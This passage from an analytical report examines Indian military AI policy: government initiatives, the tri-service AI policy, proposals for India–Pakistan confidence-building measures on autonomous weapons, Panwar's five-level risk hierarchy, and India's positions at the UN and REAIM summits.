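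Another 2026 paper comes partly from the college in Mhow that Panwar once commanded. In *Contesting the Cognitive-Cyber-Kinetic Kill Chain*, Sharma, Prakash and Patil (2026) argue that cyber campaigns increasingly begin by manipulating people, before any malicious code appears. An attacker might spread a rumour about unpaid allowances, send soldiers a false link for checking their pay, and use the stolen passwords to enter a network. They treat these steps as phases of one campaign and ask defenders to watch for the first. They draw on an experimental framework called PRAHAAR, which the college developed with the Indian Institute of Technology in Indore, a partnership close to the kind Panwar wanted in 2018.

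USI also lists a 51-page paper by Lieutenant General Karanbir Singh Brar (Retd) and Priyanshu Joshi, *Unmanned Surface Vessels in Contemporary Maritime Conflict*. The title does not show whether the paper is about AI, since a person ashore can steer an unmanned vessel by radio. The same list includes a white paper by Anand and three other retired officers on bringing digital engineering into defence procurement. Panwar had criticised the procurement system eight years earlier.

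### What the government did

The defence ministry set up a task force on AI in February 2018, within weeks of Panwar's comment for MP-IDSA. In 2019 it created a project agency and a Defence AI Council under the minister, and budgeted one billion rupees a year for AI projects. That is a small sum for three services, less than the price of one modern fighter. According to Manoj Joshi of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, a roadmap for state-owned defence companies followed in August 2019. In 2022 the defence minister launched 75 AI products, including unmanned systems, speech transcription and intrusion detection. Universities had helped to develop them, so Panwar's complaint about exclusion was somewhat weaker by then. A launch is a weak measure of success, though, because it comes before anyone knows whether soldiers will use the product.

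The army acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023. In October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff and the head of DRDO launched a framework for evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* reports that an Indian member of parliament cited the framework at the United Nations in October 2026. The army also raised a Signals unit in 2024 to evaluate and adapt new technologies, including AI, a partial step towards research under the services' control. It launched an AI handbook for military leaders in 2025, according to Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025).

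The tri-service AI policy came after most of this. In *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (The Economic Times, 17 March), Pubby (2026) reported that the policy formally embraces LAWS, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analytics. Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of the three services, drew it up. It calls for close work with industry and universities and for "meaningful human oversight".

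Panwar had wanted India to develop autonomous weapons, and eight years later its armed forces adopted a policy of doing so. He had wanted the policy to come first, but they bought a swarm three years before it appeared. The phrase "meaningful human oversight" is less specific than it seems. The oversight of a LAWS must come either before launch, as in Panwar's group select, or from a person on the loop. "Oversight" is also a looser word than the "control" that campaigners for a ban demand.

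None of this shows that Panwar or USI influenced the policy. The officer who heads the joint headquarters presides over USI's Council, so USI's authors had a possible route to the policy's writers. But the ministry's task force was working in the same months as Panwar, and many others wanted the same things. Mallick's paper cannot have contributed, because he was still consulting his sources in May 2026.

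The ministry's fifteen-year capability roadmap has also changed, and the September 2025 edition includes AI-driven weapons. Sanskriti IAS's *AI roadmap for Indian Army operations* gives 2026–27 as the date for the army's full integration of AI, but Sanskriti IAS is a civil service exam preparation site, and the date needs better support.

Officials have since shown some of the interest that Panwar found lacking, but his diagnosis still holds. In January 2025, a news report, *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities*, described a pilot study of LAWS that the ministry had commissioned with MP-IDSA. The study identified the gap between India's aspirations and the current capabilities of its defence base as a key challenge. *CLAWS–Hughes Converse 2026* (Pilania and Anthal, 2026) reports that speakers at a CLAWS conference in July 2026 still saw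 execution, testing and coordination between institutions as the main difficulty.

Speakers at the conference also repeatedly called computing power India's binding constraint, ahead of talent, money and data, which Panwar had not stressed. India had gone from roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of the specialised chips that AI needs, while the leading global companies had millions. Some of this may be salesmanship, since a technology company co-organised the event and one of the claims was that India had about two years to catch up. But if the chip figures are even roughly right, Mallick's advice to build national foundation models would be expensive to follow, and adapting existing models looks even more sensible.

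India is nevertheless trying to get its military AI from a domestic supplier. On 27 October 2026 the joint headquarters signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). According to the company's account in IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), Sarvam will build tools for operations, training and decision support, and all three services will have access to the same underlying models so that lessons from one can help the others. The work may extend to target acquisition, with people keeping oversight of operational decisions.

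A shared supplier could reduce duplicate buying by the three services. It would also spread any flaw in the models to all three, which makes independent testing more important. A memorandum of understanding is normally a statement of intent, and the services still have to choose projects, pay for them and find out whether the tools work in the field.

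## The case for voluntary measures between states

Once India and Pakistan both keep autonomous weapons near their border, a mistake by one weapon could start fighting that neither government wants. Anand and Nagaich (2026) address this risk in an occasional paper for USI, where Anand directs the centre for emerging technology. They want states to adopt confidence-building measures (CBMs), voluntary steps such as hotlines or exchanges of information that make accidental conflict less likely.

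### Why they think military AI is risky

AI systems can fail when conditions differ even slightly from those in their training data, and no army can train a system on every battlefield. A model that learned to recognise tanks in the dry season may miss them in snow. Commanders can't see why a neural network gave a particular answer, so they find it hard to trust. An enemy can also poison the training data or feed false signals to the sensors.

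The operators may make things worse. Anand and Nagaich warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. They also mention the opposite fault, distrusting a system and overriding it so often that it loses its value.

Their opening example of blind trust is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They attribute civilian deaths to its "alignment and identification errors". Their source, a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, reports that officers approved targets after about twenty seconds and that commanders had decided in advance how many bystanders a strike could kill. These reported decisions were worse than a technical fault, and better software would not have changed them, though it would have corrected some of the identifications.

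Anand and Nagaich also claim that armies are for the first time using a probabilistic technology to get definite results. This is wrong, because artillery shells scatter and air defence crews often fire two missiles in case one misses. AI differs from these weapons because it may make many more errors once an enemy tries to fool it, while gunners can expect much the same scatter in war as on the range.

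Their most serious worry is speed. A general who believes that the other side's systems could find and destroy his launchers within minutes has a reason to strike first. Competition also tempts governments to cut testing short. But unmanned weapons can make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing some 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

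### What they propose

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972. Anand and Nagaich divide CBMs into two kinds. In a capability-based CBM, a state discloses what its AI systems can do, and in a behaviour-based CBM, it tells others how it would act in a given situation. For example, India would be using a capability-based CBM if it told Pakistan that a certain drone can choose its own targets, and a behaviour-based one if it promised to keep the drone away from the border in peacetime.

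They recommend that states publish their doctrines on military AI, including their red lines, and agree on a common glossary. They suggest hotlines for AI incidents, citing Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. They also want joint table-top exercises, in which officers from different countries talk through an imagined crisis. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) draws on a table-top exercise that covered buying AI systems, using them and responding to incidents, so the format is practical, though it would be harder to persuade Indian and Pakistani officers to take part together.

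Many of their other recommendations are good practice within a single army. They want compulsory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, along with certificates for operators, ethics boards and sovereign AI models. These steps might prevent accidents, but Indian red-teaming can't reassure Pakistan if Pakistan doesn't know about it. India would have to tell Pakistan how it tests its systems, which it could do without revealing the results.

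### An illustrative incident

The following case is invented. At 2:10 one morning, an Indian drone designed to attack radars is patrolling on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Jamming cuts its radio link and disrupts its navigation. It drifts across the line, detects a Pakistani air defence radar and dives on it, killing four soldiers. Ten minutes later, the local Pakistani commander asks for permission to shell the nearest Indian post.

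With a hotline, an Indian duty officer could call before the shelling starts. He could say that nobody ordered the attack, that India is bringing down its other drones of that type, and that he will call again in half an hour. This would give the Pakistani generals a reason to wait. Their radar crews could check at least part of what he said by watching whether the other drones leave.

The officer couldn't prove that the attack was an accident. Because the drone had lost its link, he might first hear of the attack from Pakistan. Anand and Nagaich warn that a government could start a conflict and blame "deviations" by its AI, and Pakistani generals would surely think of this too. If a Pakistani battery had automatically fired back within seconds, the call would come too late to prevent the first exchange, though it might prevent a second.

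India and Pakistan already have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, and its record is mixed. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. In May 2025 the two directors general agreed by phone to end four days of fighting. A new line for AI incidents would therefore add little by itself, and less than a rule that the duty officer calls within minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

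### What survives the authors' own concessions

Anand and Nagaich admit that expecting hostile states to declare their real capabilities may be "a utopian and theoretical construct", but still recommend that states disclose breakthroughs that could lead to autonomous warfare, share reviews of their operations and set up registries of algorithms. Their source for the registries is a report on public-sector algorithms. Citizens have a good claim to know how an agency makes decisions about them, but an enemy would use the same information about a weapon to work out how to fool it.

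They have more hope for measures based on behaviour, but concede that software is very hard to verify, which weakens many promises about behaviour. If India declared that a person approves every lethal strike, Pakistan could not check this, for the same reason that Panwar thought inspectors could not verify a ban. Since 2003, India has had an official policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but Pakistani planners give it little weight.

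Promises are more useful when the other side can see whether they are kept. The 1972 naval agreement barred captains from simulating attacks on each other's ships, and a captain could tell when someone broke the rule. In 1991 India and Pakistan agreed to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from each other's airspace. They could agree on a similar distance for armed drones, and neither would need to inspect the other's software to check compliance. Radar would miss some small drones but detect many of the larger ones.

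The concession about disclosure may also be too broad, because governments will reveal some facts when doing so protects them. Each January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement not to attack them. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections or require either side to say what happens inside. The two armies could similarly exchange the coordinates of dams and hospitals that their autonomous weapons must avoid.

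This leaves a reasonable case for a few measures that are easy to adopt, which is less than Anand and Nagaich claim. They conclude that multilateral CBMs appear to be "the only pragmatic solution", since neither strict control nor a blanket ban is feasible. But the failure of other options doesn't make this one sufficient. A hotline can help two governments that both want to avoid a war, but it doesn't protect villagers if a government deliberately sends an unreliable weapon after militants. A record of incidents would show how much CBMs achieve, especially if states began to report failures that their rivals had not noticed.

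### The panel and the unofficial talks

USI's authors have also discussed these risks with foreigners. USI of India's *Mitigation of Risks in AI-Enabled Military Systems* records a panel with a team working under INHR, a Geneva non-profit that helps people gain access to the United Nations. The team had five members:

- Eric Richardson, INHR's president and a law professor
- Lieutenant General John Shanahan (Retd), the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center
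- Barry O'Sullivan, a former vice chair of the European Commission's expert panel on AI
- Iben Yde, a law professor at the Royal Danish Defence College
- Panwar

Anand moderated. The team had spent two years steering a Track II dialogue (security talks between non-officials) with experts from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and India. It had also presented its views at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. Anand ran a breakout session at the second, in Seoul in September 2024.

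The dialogue is one of the measures that Anand and Nagaich recommend. It is most useful to India in relation to China, because retired officers can discuss possible accidents without committing their governments. USI does not list Pakistan among the participants, although a drone accident on India's border with Pakistan is one of the likelier reasons India would need a confidence-building measure.

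At least two members of the team have tried to rank the risks. Shanahan proposed a five-tier hierarchy in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2024), and Panwar published his own five-level hierarchy.

### Panwar's risk hierarchy

Panwar's book chapter *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024) classifies weapons by five properties: how the weapon links its sensors to its shooters, how autonomous it is, what kind of target it attacks, whether it is purely defensive, and whether it is nuclear. These properties can combine in 108 ways, which he reduces to ten classes of weapon. He then adds two classes of software that only supports decisions, and assigns the twelve classes to five risk levels.

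| Level | Main contents | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, keep learning after deployment, or seek out people | Ban |
| 2. High | Armed swarms, most other fully autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous nuclear weapons | Strict controls from design to use |
| 3. Medium | Purely defensive autonomous weapons, other semi-autonomous weapons | Rigorous testing and lighter review |
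| 4. Trust requirements | Software that suggests attacks to commanders | Explainable AI when it matures, and training against automation bias |
| 5. Negligible | Software for logistics and maintenance | Voluntary codes of conduct |

Panwar opposed a ban in 2018, but in 2024 he argued that states must not develop Level 1 weapons. He now wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons that keep learning after deployment, which he had previously only advised engineers to avoid. He also rejects autonomous drones that hunt people anywhere, not just among civilians. He still considers the desert swarm permissible, but high-risk. Two of his three prohibitions are close to the ICRC's 2021 recommendations.

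Panwar has not solved the problem of verification. He writes that outsiders may be unable to observe how autonomous a weapon is, that software can easily switch it from one mode to another, and that only its developer or user would know its risk level. In 2018 this was one of his two main arguments against a ban, but he now supports three bans. His answer seems to be self-interest, because no commander wants a weapon that behaves unpredictably and might kill his own troops. This is convincing for weapons that keep learning, but less so for drones that seek out people, since an army facing infantry in trenches might want them badly.

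The ranking has other weaknesses. Panwar puts every weapon above every decision-support system because he assumes that systems that don't release weapons are less dangerous. Lavender would therefore rank below a Turkish TB2 drone whose crew approves each shot, although a system that recommends thousands of people as targets can do far more harm than one drone. Panwar also puts armed swarms in Level 2, but puts an Israeli swarm in Level 3 in his worked examples.

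He does make a good case for discussing weapons class by class. States that disagree about autonomous weapons in general may still agree about nuclear ones, or about guns that shoot down missiles.

### Where the 2018 and 2026 texts agree and differ

Panwar's 2018 monograph and Anand and Nagaich's 2026 paper both reject a blanket ban on autonomous weapons. But Anand and Nagaich say only that a ban isn't feasible, and they take the objections to these weapons more seriously than Panwar did.

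Panwar disagrees most clearly with Anand and Nagaich about predictability. Panwar thought that freezing and testing a system would make it predictable enough, while Anand and Nagaich think its behaviour in a complex battle will always be suspect. In a fair trial, the army would first set an acceptable error rate, and an independent red team would then test a frozen system using unfamiliar terrain and decoys. If the system stayed below that rate, Panwar would be right about that weapon, though not necessarily about others.

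Anand and Nagaich describe significant human control over targeting and weapon release as "an established norm". Panwar's group select, in which the commander's choice comes before launch, is compatible with this norm if "release" means the launch, but not if it means the moment when the drone attacks. Panwar's view has become stricter. In 2024 he considered "any enemy tank" in the battlespace too loose a description, and he counted a weapon as fully autonomous even when a person supervises it, because battle may move too fast for that person to intervene.

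The norm is also less established than Anand and Nagaich suggest. In September 2026 the United States and Russia got the CCW expert group's draft changed to drop a requirement that people review AI-selected targets, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed. They may have objected more to the wording of an international text than to the practice, but a norm needs more support from states than this.

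Experiments could settle part of the question of control. Researchers could plant false targets among real ones and count how many operators catch at different speeds. If operators under time pressure catch very few, approving each target is largely a formality, and choosing targets before launch would sacrifice little human control. The results would not settle whether a person ought to make each decision to kill.

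Both texts treat autonomy in software as hard to verify, but Panwar still wanted a convention in 2018, while Anand and Nagaich prefer voluntary measures. Whether it is that hard could be tested by giving inspectors two outwardly identical drones, only one of which needs human approval to attack, and mission logs that the owner has had a chance to alter. If the inspectors could reliably tell which drone was which, both texts would be too pessimistic about verification, and binding rules would look more attractive.

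### India's official position

India set out its view for the UN Secretary-General in *AI in the military domain and its implications* (2025). It wants any regulation to cover the uses of military AI rather than the technology, which is close to Panwar's scenarios of 2018. The ban he later proposed on weapons that keep learning would fit less well with India's position, since it would prohibit a technical feature wherever an army uses it. India also supports the view that AI could improve compliance with IHL, and calls human judgement and oversight "essential". The paper doesn't mention hotlines or any other CBM.

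India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence in October 2024, but its submission says it "is developing" one. In February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that India had developed the framework, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026). It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Fairness and privacy matter more for a recruitment database than for a drone that must distinguish military from civilian vehicles. If India shared its test methods with other states, the framework could serve as a confidence-building measure.

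Misri also said that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, which is the kind of declared red line that Anand and Nagaich want. India has been less willing to support such limits in UN resolutions. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks. In December 2023, India was one of four states to vote against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

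India has also stayed out of the REAIM declarations, although they are not legally binding. Anand ran a session at the 2024 summit in Seoul, where 61 states endorsed the "Blueprint for Action". Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists Pakistan among them. India did not endorse the blueprint and took a "wait and watch" approach, as Prasad (2024) wrote for CENJOWS.

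India again did not endorse the summit document in 2026. The *A Coruña Declaration*, published by Spain's Foreign Ministry (2026), lists 45 states that endorsed the third summit's document, including Pakistan but not India. Nuclear policy is unlikely to be the reason, since RSIS notes that the document omits human control over nuclear weapons. India was far from alone, since 85 states attended and neither the United States nor China endorsed the document. Endorsement is also a poor guide to how a state will behave. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul document and, by India's account, sent hundreds of drones across the border eight months later.

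India still supports the general principle, and at the UN in November 2026 it called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). It could also adopt the most useful confidence-building measures without joining REAIM. A rule for faster hotline calls, or a minimum distance for armed drones, would need only Pakistan's agreement.
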